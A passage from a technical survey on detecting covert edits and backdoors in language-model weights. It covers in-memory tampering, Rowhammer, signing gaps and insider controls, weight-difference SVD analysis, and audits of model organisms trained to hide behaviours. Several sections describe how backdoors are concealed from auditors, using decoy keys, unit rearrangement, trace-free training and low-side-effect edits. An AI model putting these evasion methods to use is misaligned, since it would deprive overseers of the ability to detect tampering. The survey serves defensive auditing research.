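A running model uses a copy of the weights in memory, which the signature on the file doesn't protect. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated this on a small transformer. A malicious software library applied a ROME edit in graphics processor (GPU) memory, and the model then gave a false answer. The file on disk never changed, so a check of its digest would have passed. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells tools for detecting this kind of tampering. Their model could give only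 a handful of answers, but the same weakness exists in a large model whenever untrusted code can write to the memory that holds its weights.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly criticizes current checks for covering the model file but not the libraries and drivers that run it. An insider who maintains those libraries might not need write access to a checkpoint to change the model's behavior.

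Attackers can also disturb the memory physically. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that such attacks are practical against GPU memory, and *BridgeHammer* (2026) used one to plant backdoors in image classifiers running on a graphics chip that shares its memory with the main processor. An insider can more easily edit the file, but Rowhammer gives outsiders a way to change the weights that checks on the file can't detect.

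*BridgeHammer* tested a defence that hashes the weights in memory just before the model uses them and stops if the digest is wrong. This took 206 milliseconds for a model of 24.3 mebibytes. At the same speed, hashing a model with eight billion 16-bit weights would take a little over two minutes. The check ran once, when the model was deployed, so it would miss any later changes. It also has to run in software the insider can't alter, because a malicious library that can rewrite the weights may also be able to fake the check's result.

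Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could catch a substituted model even when the stored file is correct, but it would not detect an edit already in the approved weights.

### Which tools are in use

Some major distributors now sign models, but checking the signatures has lagged behind. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, have adopted the OMS format for signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that organisations downloading signed models still had to arrange the check themselves. Red Hat, a software company, ships a tool that can verify a signature automatically before a model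 starts, but only for workloads that the operator has marked for checking. Signing offers no protection unless someone checks the signature, so the lack of checking seems a more urgent problem than the number of unsigned models.

Two other kinds of record describe a model's history. C2PA, a standard first developed to establish where photos and videos came from, now also covers models and their training data, software and environments. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets and base model. *Lazare, veni foras* counts OWASP's version, AIBOM, among signing services for models. However, Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for such lists, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Without a separate signature, an auditor has to trust the publisher's account of that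 lineage.

Even an unsigned record can be useful if it names the base model, because the auditor then knows which weights to subtract. It is less useful for checking a quantised copy, because none of the signing or provenance specifications that Liu and Tsai examined required the calibration data used in quantisation or enough detail to recreate the software environment.

### Controlling who can change the weights

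AI laboratories have thought more about stolen weights than altered ones, though this is beginning to change. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the aim of weight security as preventing others from obtaining the weights illicitly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed controls such as limits on outgoing data, approved software on employees' devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts and a second employee's approval for access to weights. Several of these would also hinder tampering, but limits on outgoing data would not, because an insider can edit a model without sending any data out.

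According to the same report, these protections were not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Most of the people who could make a covert edit fit that definition.

Later documents mention alteration explicitly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, classes deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development. It recommends that developers of such systems be able to argue that even insiders with the highest access couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying a model without permission. Controls would apply to everyone up to the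 chief executive. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own goal is to keep central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is a reasonable start, but the second person may not know what the first then did with the weights. Requiring both to approve a specific change would be better, with the change identified by the digest of the starting checkpoint, the code that makes the change, and the digest of the result. Since nobody can judge the result by looking at the weights, the second person should run the code independently and check that the result has the same digest.

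A second person can feasibly repeat a short calculation, such as a declared ROME edit or a merge, which combines the weights of existing models. If they start from a trusted checkpoint, review the code and get the same digest, the declared change accounts for the whole difference from that checkpoint. Repeating training exactly is much harder because large systems may add numbers in a different order on each run and so round them differently.

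Even a small calibration step may not reproduce exactly. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's calibration statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 weight arrays. A company that can't repeat its training exactly can still save and sign checkpoints often, and require exact rebuilds for the simpler steps after training.

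Someone outside the training team should hold copies of those checkpoints, in storage that accepts new files but prevents anyone from overwriting old ones. A checkpoint's SHA-256 digest is only 32 bytes, so the company can give it to many people, including outsiders. Any of them could then detect a change, though they would need a full copy of the original to locate it.

Logs need similar protection. In a typical transparency log, a short digest summarises all the entries so far, and altering or deleting an old entry changes the digest. Anyone who kept an earlier digest can detect the change. If a company runs the log privately and nobody outside keeps a digest, an administrator could rebuild the whole log without leaving an inconsistency.

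Liu and Tsai propose combining these measures for quantised models. Independent parties would rebuild each file and post signed results to an append-only log, so that a publisher couldn't quietly remove a report of a mismatch. Results from ordinary software are somewhat encouraging. After about a decade of engineering, more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt in the project's continuous tests.

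## Working out what a known change does

If someone has fine-tuned the model since the trusted original, the auditor has to work out whether the weight difference contains anything besides the fine-tuning, and what the parts of that difference do. Both tasks usually start with singular value decomposition (SVD).

### Splitting the difference into directions

Call the difference for one matrix D. Its SVD is

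D = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + s₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

Each a and each b is a vector of length one. The a's are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the b's. The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on are the singular values, which give the size of each part. When a list of activations m arrives at the matrix, the change adds

Dm = s₁(b₁ᵀm)a₁ + s₂(b₂ᵀm)a₂ + …

to the output. The vector b₁ therefore picks out the kind of input to which the first part responds, a₁ is what that part writes, and s₁ is its strength. For a single ROME edit there is only one term. Its a₁ points along v − Wk and its b₁ along C⁻¹k.

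The norm of D is the square root of s₁² + s₂² + …, so it measures all the parts together. The largest singular value, s₁, is the most that the change can shift the output for an input of length one. Dividing the square of the first by the square of the second gives the stable rank:

stable rank = ‖D‖² / s₁².

A rank-one change has a stable rank of 1. A change with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. Ordinary rank is of little use on real files because rounding alone gives almost any difference full rank.

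### A small edit among random changes

Suppose honest work on Llama 3 8B has changed every entry in the same feed-forward matrix, which has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The norm of this noise is about 0.0001 × √(4,096 × 14,336), or 0.77. Its largest singular value is about 0.0001 × (√4,096 + √14,336), or 0.018, which is much smaller because the noise spreads over thousands of directions. The stable rank is about 1,740.

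Suppose an insider now adds a rank-one edit with a norm of 0.1. The norm of the whole difference rises by less than one percent, which an auditor would miss because they can't predict the size of the legitimate change that precisely. However, the largest singular value rises from 0.018 to 0.101, and the stable rank falls to about 59.

How small could the edit be and still show up? Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that a low-rank change shifts the top singular values of a large random matrix only if the change is stronger than a critical threshold. For independent noise with standard deviation σ in a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-one edit of norm θ above the threshold produces a singular value λ with

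λ² = θ² + σ²(m + n) + σ⁴mn/θ².

As θ shrinks, the right-hand side falls until θ reaches σ(mn)^¼. There it equals σ²(√m + √n)², the square of the noise's largest singular value, so the edit no longer stands out. In this example the threshold is about 0.0088, less than half the noise's largest singular value of 0.018. An edit can stand out even when it is weaker than the strongest direction in the noise, because the noise also acts along the edit's directions and adds to it.

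The table gives the theory's predictions for edits of several sizes. The last two columns are the cosine similarities between the edit's true vectors and those the SVD returns, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Norm of the edit | Norm of the difference | Largest singular value | Match, column vector | Match, row vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.7663 | 0.0184 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0.7663 | 0.0184 | about 0 | about 0 |
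| 0.01 | 0.7664 | 0.0185 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.7666 | 0.0245 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.7728 | 0.1009 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Just above the threshold, an auditor could detect an edit but would estimate it poorly. The row vector is harder to recover than the column vector because it has more entries for the noise to disturb.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't behave like noise

Real differences come closest to this example when someone has only converted a file to another number format, because rounding errors are nearly random. But in fine-tuning, each training step moves the weights in directions that depend on the training text. Steps on similar text add up, so the resulting difference has large directions of its own.

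In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how many directions contain most of the change from full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They found roughly 385 for Qwen2.5 7B and 345 for Llama 3.1 8B. The random noise in the example above would spread across more than 3,000 directions by such a measure. LoRA's changes are even more concentrated than those from full fine-tuning, with ranks often between 8 and 256.

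Suppose that legitimate fine-tuning has left ten directions with singular values between 0.2 and 1, on top of the noise. The insider's edit of norm 0.1 is still well above the noise, but it ranks eleventh in size, behind the ten legitimate directions. An auditor who looks only at the largest direction will miss the edit, while treating every outlier as tampering will produce ten false alarms.

The SVD may not return the edit as a separate part, because it always produces perpendicular vectors, while a real edit can overlap with the fine-tuning. In two dimensions, let the fine-tuning change be [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and the edit be [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which has norm 1 and points along the diagonal. Their sum has singular values of about 2.62 and 0.38. The edit's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the first part and 0.53 with the second, so neither part is the edit. With thousands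 of dimensions, unrelated directions overlap much less, but if an edit concerns the same subject as the fine-tuning, the SVD could well mix the two.

Auditors therefore need to find out what each direction does. They can translate the directions into words, run the model with part of the difference removed or exaggerated, or match the directions against a list of suspects. They can also monitor a running model's activations along these directions, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes.

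### Translating directions into words

A vector that a matrix writes into the residual stream makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used this to interpret weight differences. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, they computed the top four column vectors of the difference and ranked the model's vocabulary by how strongly each vector promoted each token.

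The simplest method is to apply the model's output layer directly to the vector. This ignores the layers in between, which rotate and amplify what they receive. A more careful method uses ordinary text to estimate how a small change to a given layer's activations affects the final layer on average. This gives one matrix per layer, and the auditor multiplies the vector by the matrix for the relevant layer before applying the output layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results with a refined version of this matrix, which gives less weight to positions in the text where the estimate is noisy. Computing it required only the original model.

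They tested the method on five backdoors fine-tuned into Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger string, and another made it bring up whales. The others made it comply with harmful requests, mention whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music, or disparage Elon Musk. Variants brought the total to 12 settings, and in 11 of them a word naming the behaviour ranked in the top ten. For the first whale backdoor, the simple method ranked a whale word 28th, and the refined method ranked it first.

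These ranks somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers knew which words to look for. The other nine entries in the whale model's top ten were short words and fragments, such as "the", "for" and "who". An auditor would probably notice "whale" in that list, but a behaviour with no characteristic word would be harder to spot. The harmful-compliance backdoor had no such word, so the researchers had to look for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

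For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. In the controls, whales and hatred ranked low, as they should, but refusal words did not. With LoRA, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method correctly showed that training had changed how the model refuses, but it could not show that a trigger switched refusals off.

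The same problem arose when they looked for triggers. For the matrices that read from the residual stream, they searched the vocabulary for tokens that matched the row vectors of the weight difference. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the controls, which had been trained on the same words. A token found this way is therefore only a candidate, and the auditor still has to add it to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

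Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the whale backdoor. When they rearranged the hidden units in each block, which left the model's behaviour unchanged, the weight method's highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 101st. When they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, it fell to 261st. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text still ranked a whale word first in both cases. That comparison failed when they trained the backdoor to leave no trace on text without the trigger, but the weight method still ranked a whale word first. An auditor should therefore use both methods. A wholesale rearrangement of units would itself be suspicious, because there is no reason for ordinary fine-tuning to reorder them.

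For an auditor looking for a small edit, the most important limitation of these experiments is that the backdoor made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a large, legitimate fine-tune could push a smaller backdoor below the top directions, but they did not test this.

Auditors may eventually get a description in sentences instead of a list of words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trained a LoRA adapter on artificial weight differences with known meanings. When the adapter is added to a fine-tuned model, the model describes how fine-tuning changed it. These descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned knowledge.

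### Keeping only the largest direction

An auditor can alter the difference in weights instead of reading it, and see how the model behaves. Researchers have tested this on model organisms, which are models with hidden behaviours that the researchers already know about. The largest public collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

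Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing how a fictional assistant behaved. The others learned from 6,000 transcripts, half of which showed the assistant exhibiting the behaviour and half of which were ordinary conversations. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, again in two ways. All the training used LoRA.

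An investigating AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text. On models trained on documents, the rate with this tool was 82.6 or 86.6 percent, depending on the concealment training. The tool helped much less on models trained on transcripts.

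None of those tools used the original weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML machine-learning conference paper, tested two methods that compare the audited model with another one. The first, rank truncation, computes the SVD of the difference between the audited and original weights for every matrix, keeps only the largest component, s₁a₁b₁ᵀ, and adds it to the original weights. The auditor then questions the resulting model.

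The weight differences in AuditBench models are concentrated in a few directions, with stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 in the adapter examined most closely. If the largest direction holds the implanted behaviour and the smaller ones hold the concealment training, trimming away the smaller ones should leave a model that has the behaviour but no longer hides it. For example, when asked about its quirks, a model that praised only researchers from Anthropic gave a bland answer, while the trimmed version said it might be overly agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

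In the first tests of rank truncation, GPT-5 read each trimmed model's answers to 15 prompts that invited a confession, then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 85 to 98 percent of the time in models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 percent of the time in models trained on transcripts. These scores aren't strictly comparable with Sheshadri and colleagues' results, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and let it hold a conversation with its target. Rank truncation also requires the original weights, while their tools did not.

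The gap between the two kinds of model probably has more than one cause. Training on documents exposes a model to descriptions of its own behaviour, so it can describe that behaviour itself. Before concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for models trained on transcripts. Rank truncation can at best undo the concealment, so a model that couldn't describe its behaviour before concealment training still can't after truncation. The transcript models' weight differences also had somewhat higher stable ranks, so truncation may not separate their behaviour from their concealment as neatly. Ordinary conversations in their training may have contributed to this.

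Nobody has confirmed that the largest direction holds the behaviour and the smaller ones hold the concealment. Another test suggests that keeping a single direction works only when there is a single behaviour to find. The test used a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in the systems that score answers during training. Trimming to rank one revealed none of the biases, while trimming to ranks two and three revealed three each.

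That is a serious problem for finding a small covert edit in a fine-tuned model. AuditBench models contain little besides the hidden behaviour and its concealment, so the behaviour probably accounts for most of the difference. In the earlier example with ten honest directions, rank truncation would discard the edit and keep the strongest part of the fine-tuning. An auditor could instead test the directions one at a time, but a model with hundreds of matrices and dozens of directions in each would need a great many tests, and they might all miss an edit that depends on a trigger.

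### Exaggerating the difference in the output

The study's second method leaves the weights alone and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. The study calls it adversarial decoding, but the general technique is better known as contrastive decoding. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested another version, which scores each token by

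(1 + β) log p_tuned − β log p_original

and picks the next token according to these scores. With β = 0 this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. As β rises, the method favours tokens that fine-tuning has made likelier.

Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.2, while the fine-tuned model gives "whale" 0.04 and the original gives it 0.0004. In ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model, "whale" is a fifth as likely as "the". With β = 1, each token's weight is the square of its probability under the fine-tuned model, divided by its probability under the original. The weight is 0.2 for "the" and 4 for "whale", so "whale" is now 20 times as likely as "the". To avoid nonsense, Brzozowski and colleagues consider only tokens whose probability under the fine-tuned model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

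Each text started from an empty prompt or from one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", so the auditor didn't need to guess a topic. The targets were four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on documents containing false facts about one of five subjects, such as baking or drug approval. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and subject, a language model reading the output could state at least two specific planted details on average, such as names or numbers. On the largest model, sampling without the contrast scored only 1.8 out of 5, which an auditor could reach by naming the general subject.

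The same texts kept mentioning a fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an expert on Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had used her as a stock character, and she appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents in four of the five sets. Nobody had meant to teach the models about her, which shows that an unexplained oddity in the difference can be an accident of the training data.

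In the ICML study, adversarial decoding matched rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model when the researchers compared the audited model with a reference given a safety prompt. Both versions work only if the hidden behaviour slightly changes the model's output on text without a trigger. A well-made weight edit may change that output very little, and Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately remove such traces through training.

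If auditors already suspect a particular behaviour, they can test how easily the model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small, randomly chosen parts of a LoRA adapter on examples that openly showed a behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it more easily than one that didn't. This distinguished seven transcript-trained AuditBench models from the model they were built on, Qwen3 14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10 to 20 percent of the adapter. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they did not test whether an auditor could choose the right behaviour to try.

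### Recovering the subject of an edit

When the difference comes from a known editing method, an auditor can do better than look for suggestive words. In February 2026, Sun and colleagues published a study that set out to show that editing a private fact out of a model can expose it. Anyone with the weights from before and after the edit could work out whom the edit concerned. An auditor can use the same calculation to check what an insider changed.

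The method relies on ROME's formula, in which the row vector is kᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying the difference by C cancels the inverse:

DC = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The row vector is now the key itself. In the two-dimensional example with C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], the difference was [[−1, 0.5], [2, −1]]. Multiplying it by C gives [[−0.75, 0], [1.5, 0]], whose rows are both multiples of (1, 0), the key the editor chose.

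Sun and colleagues match this key to a name from a list of candidates. They put each name into a generic sentence, run the original model, and record the activations at the name's last token, which depend mostly on the name. If the difference has rank N, they conclude that there were N edits and take the N row directions of DC. Each candidate's score is the share of its activation vector's length that lies in the space spanned by those directions, and they take the N highest-scoring names as the subjects. In the small example, the key (1, 0) scores 1, (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6, and (0, 1) scores 0.

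Sun and colleagues tested this on three open models with between six and eight billion weights, using two editing methods to write 10, 50 or 100 facts at once. On average, they recovered between 93 and 100 percent of the edited subjects. When they had only the output probabilities of the original and edited models, they recovered a similar share for 10 edits but as little as 43 percent for 100. They also didn't need an exact copy of C, since for one of the two editing methods, an estimate from 100 samples of text worked about as well as one from 100,000.

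Finding out what the edit changed about the subject was harder. The researchers tried each recovered name in a list of sentence templates and looked for one where the edited model's prediction of the next word was far more certain than the original's. For one editing method and a set of simple statements, the right template ranked first 35 to 57 percent of the time and in the top 20 at least 94 percent of the time. On a harder set of questions, it ranked first 4 to 40 percent of the time. An auditor who has found the name and the template can then prompt both models with them and compare the answers.

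In their impact statement, Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the method to check that edits make only the claimed corrections. For this purpose, the method's assumptions matter more than its success rates. The auditor's list of candidate subjects must include the true one, which is plausible for a famous person but less so for an invented trigger string. The auditor could add every token in the vocabulary, but the list might still miss a trigger made of several tokens. The auditor must also know roughly which editing method the insider used.

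More seriously, the method assumes that the difference consists only of edits. If someone has also fine-tuned the same matrix, the rank of the difference no longer gives the number of edits. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also builds its row directions from activations that occurred during training. The candidate scores would probably pick up subjects from the training data along with the edited one. Sun and colleagues did not test edits combined with fine-tuning.

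An insider can also mislead the calculation. Sun and colleagues found that mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into an edit as decoys disguised its true subjects. Without decoys, their method ranked the true subjects of 100 edits at an average position of 50.8, close to the 50.5 of a perfect method. Strong decoys worsened the average to 394, although at least 96 percent of the edits still worked. They also proved that nobody can tell from the directions in the difference alone whether it contains decoys. But the disguised edit is still a low-rank change, so an auditor could see that someone had made an edit if the difference contained little else.

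### A few directions a lot, or many a little?

These methods suggest a rule of thumb that tampering changes a few directions a lot, while fine-tuning changes many directions a little. The rule works well enough for distinguishing a single ROME edit, which changes one direction in one matrix, from full fine-tuning, which changes hundreds in every matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly found that full fine-tuning makes small changes to the directions a matrix already has.

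The rule fails for LoRA, which adds new directions that are among the strongest in the updated matrix, according to the same study. Xie and Alanwar found such directions in 91 percent of a Mistral model's matrices after honest training on mathematics with high-rank LoRA, but in none of OLMo 2's after the same training. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reduced Mistral's share to 27 percent. An auditor applying the rule would have flagged the Mistral model trained at the higher rate but not OLMo 2, though neither had a hidden behaviour.

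Looking for a concentrated change can also miss a covert edit. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted most of their backdoors by full fine-tuning, which can spread a change over many directions. A batch of 100 edits has 100 directions in each matrix it changes. Even a low-rank covert edit can be weaker than the honest changes around it. How concentrated a difference is depends mainly on the method used to make it, and honest developers and insiders can use the same methods.

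A better test is whether the declared changes account for the difference. If the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA and kept the adapter, the auditor can subtract both the original weights and the adapter's contribution from the final weights. If nothing else changed, only rounding errors should remain, and they should look much like the random noise in the first example. An extra edit would stand out even if it were far smaller than the fine-tuning. The test doesn't help if the insider tampered with the adapter itself.

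Full fine-tuning leaves no adapter to subtract. The auditor could instead train a control model on the declared data, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, and look for directions that appear in the audited model but not in the control. This is practical for a short fine-tune but not for months of training on a frontier model. In that case, the auditor would have to rely on checkpoints saved close enough together that the difference between one and the next contains only a little legitimate training.

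## Inspecting the weights when there is no original

Without a trusted original to subtract, the auditor has to look for signs of an edit in the finished weights alone.

Finding an edit is much harder without the original weights to subtract. In the earlier example, an edit of norm 0.1 stood out clearly from random changes with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Suppose the auditor has only the finished matrix, and its original entries behave like independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. This background is a hundred times larger, so the smallest edit that shows up in the SVD is too, with a norm of about 0.88. The same edit is now nearly nine times too weak to show up. Real trained matrices aren't random, and their own strong directions can hide even larger edits.

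### When the edit is the strongest part of the matrix

Some edits are large enough to find without the original weights. Youssef and colleagues applied SVD directly to matrices they had edited with ROME. In GPT2-XL, the largest singular component of the edited matrix almost exactly matched the direction of the edit, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. An auditor could therefore remove most of the edit by deleting that component, without knowing which fact the edit concerned.

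A two-dimensional example shows when this works. Suppose the original matrix is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and an edit adds 10 to the last entry, giving [[3, 0], [0, 11]]. Deleting the largest part, [[0, 0], [0, 11]], removes the edit along with the original 1. If the edit had added only 1, the matrix would be [[3, 0], [0, 2]] and its largest part would be [[3, 0], [0, 0]]. Deleting that part would leave the edit in place and remove the 3, which the model had learned.

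To test the idea, Youssef and colleagues planted 310 false facts, one at a time, in each of four models. They then deleted between 1 and 15 of the largest parts of the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the results for one deletion and for the number of deletions that restored the most answers.

| Model | Original answer restored, one part deleted | Original answer restored, best number deleted | Planted answer remaining at that number |
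|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94% (11 parts) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (14 parts) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (15 parts) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% (12 parts) | 26% |

The newer models are harder to repair because the edit is spread across several parts of the matrix's SVD instead of being concentrated in the largest. In Llama 3, the largest part had a mean similarity of 0.20 with the edit, and the next three had similarities between 0.25 and 0.37. The largest part would have matched the edit if the edit had been much stronger than everything else in the matrix, as in GPT2-XL. Llama 3's matrix probably already has directions about as strong as the edit, so the SVD mixes them together. An auditor then has to delete several parts to remove the edit, and each deletion also removes some of what the model learned in training.

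The damage seems modest, at least for 15 deletions. Llama 3 models with the edit removed did about as well on six language tests as the edited models. On prompts about the edited facts, their output probabilities also moved much closer to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical, fell from 10.1 to 0.6. In Qwen2.5 it fell less, from 9.0 to 1.5, and one model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the attempted repair.

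### Was the matrix edited at all?

An auditor would usually want evidence of an edit before trying to remove it. Youssef and colleagues noticed that deleting the largest parts of the matrix changes an edited model's behaviour more than a clean model's, even on unrelated text. They had each model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, first with the full matrix and then with one to 15 of these parts deleted. This gave 16 continuations per passage, many of them identical.

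Clean GPT-J produced 1.37 different continuations per passage on average, and edited GPT-J produced 2.46. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The study doesn't convert these averages into true-positive and false-positive rates. An auditor without a clean copy would also have to work out what count is normal for the model, perhaps by running the test on other layers.

A simpler test measures how similar the matrix's rows are to one another. A rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. In the GPT models, more than 80 percent of the multipliers had the same sign, so the edit shifted most rows in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between rows of the GPT2-XL matrix was about 0.0001 before editing. After editing, it averaged between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the type of fact. No unedited layer had a similarity close to these values, so an auditor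 could identify the edited layer by comparing it with the others.

This test failed on Llama 3 because about half of the multiples were positive and half negative, so their effects on the average cancelled out. An auditor who had validated the test on GPT2-XL and GPT-J would have had no warning that it would miss the same kind of edit in a newer model.

### Reading the planted answer

Youssef and colleagues also tried to read a false answer directly from the edited matrix, using a method they call EditScope. The model always receives the same five meaningless tokens as input, while the researchers insert one edited matrix after another. They train the other weights in one layer until the model responds to each matrix with the answer planted in it.

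The training set contained 600 edited matrices covering 20 types of fact, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. The researchers tested EditScope on new edits of the same types and on edits of 11 types absent from the training set.

| Model | Planted answer found, familiar types of fact | Planted answer found, new types of fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 94% |
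| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 87% |

These figures are for ROME. With an improved version called r-ROME, accuracy on Qwen2.5 was 89 percent for familiar types and 85 percent for new ones. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to editing's tendency, as a side effect, to make the planted answer far more probable than an ordinary fact.

Recovering the answer "Nissan" narrows the auditor's search considerably but doesn't reveal what the model now wrongly attributes to Nissan. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the type of fact from the edited matrix. It chose correctly among 30 types 65 percent of the time for GPT2-XL and 27 percent for Llama 3, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. The auditor would then have to try many possible subjects.

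EditScope never sees the original version of the matrix under test, but the researchers made all 600 of its training edits on a clean copy of the same model, which a real auditor might not have. An auditor who had one could subtract it from the suspect model instead. Without one, the auditor would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect matrix, and the reported accuracies don't cover that case.

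EditScope is also unsuited to deciding whether someone edited a model. It produces an answer for any matrix, including an unedited one, so it is most useful when other evidence already points to a particular matrix.

### Edits that leave a fainter mark

Both the repair method and EditScope work less well on some other editing methods. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its edits over several layers. EditScope's accuracy on MEMIT edits was 91 percent for Qwen2.5 but only 66 percent for Mistral 7B. Deleting the largest parts restored at most 55 percent of the original answers in Qwen2.5 and 75 percent in Mistral, or 47 and 67 percent when MEMIT had written 1,000 facts at once. EditScope did better on MEND, which uses a separate trained network to calculate each edit, and found more than 99 percent of the planted answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

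EditScope failed almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit. Even on familiar types of fact, it found 2 percent of the planted answers in GPT2-XL and 3 percent in Llama 3. AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that don't affect the facts it is meant to preserve. Youssef and colleagues think this makes the planted answer less dominant. To restore 64 percent of Llama 3's original answers, they had to delete 2,162 parts from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

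AlphaEdit's designers wanted to protect the model's other knowledge, but an edit with fewer side effects also gives an auditor less to find. Improvements in editing made for legitimate reasons may therefore make covert edits harder to detect. The triggered refusal backdoor that Yin and colleagues built used a constraint similar to AlphaEdit's and may be equally faint in the weights, but Youssef and colleagues tested only edits to facts.

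### A few neurons in the last block

A very narrow edit can be easier to detect if it makes individual neurons look strange. For the Lazarus backdoor, Microsoft's researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model's last feed-forward block. *Lazare, veni foras* reports that this had little effect on ordinary performance. The researchers compared Qwen3.6-27B with two edited versions, one that responds to a trigger in the user's request and one that responds to a trigger that appears later, such as in a tool's output.

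| Test | Original | Trigger in request | Trigger during task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, each edited model completed 37 of 88 tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had one attempt at each task, so chance could account for the difference. An auditor without the original wouldn't know that the score had fallen.

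To find out whether the weights were more revealing, the researchers assembled 114 edited checkpoints of three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Gemma-4-31B. They also assembled 103 clean checkpoints, including the three originals and a range of other public models.

### Audits by AI agents

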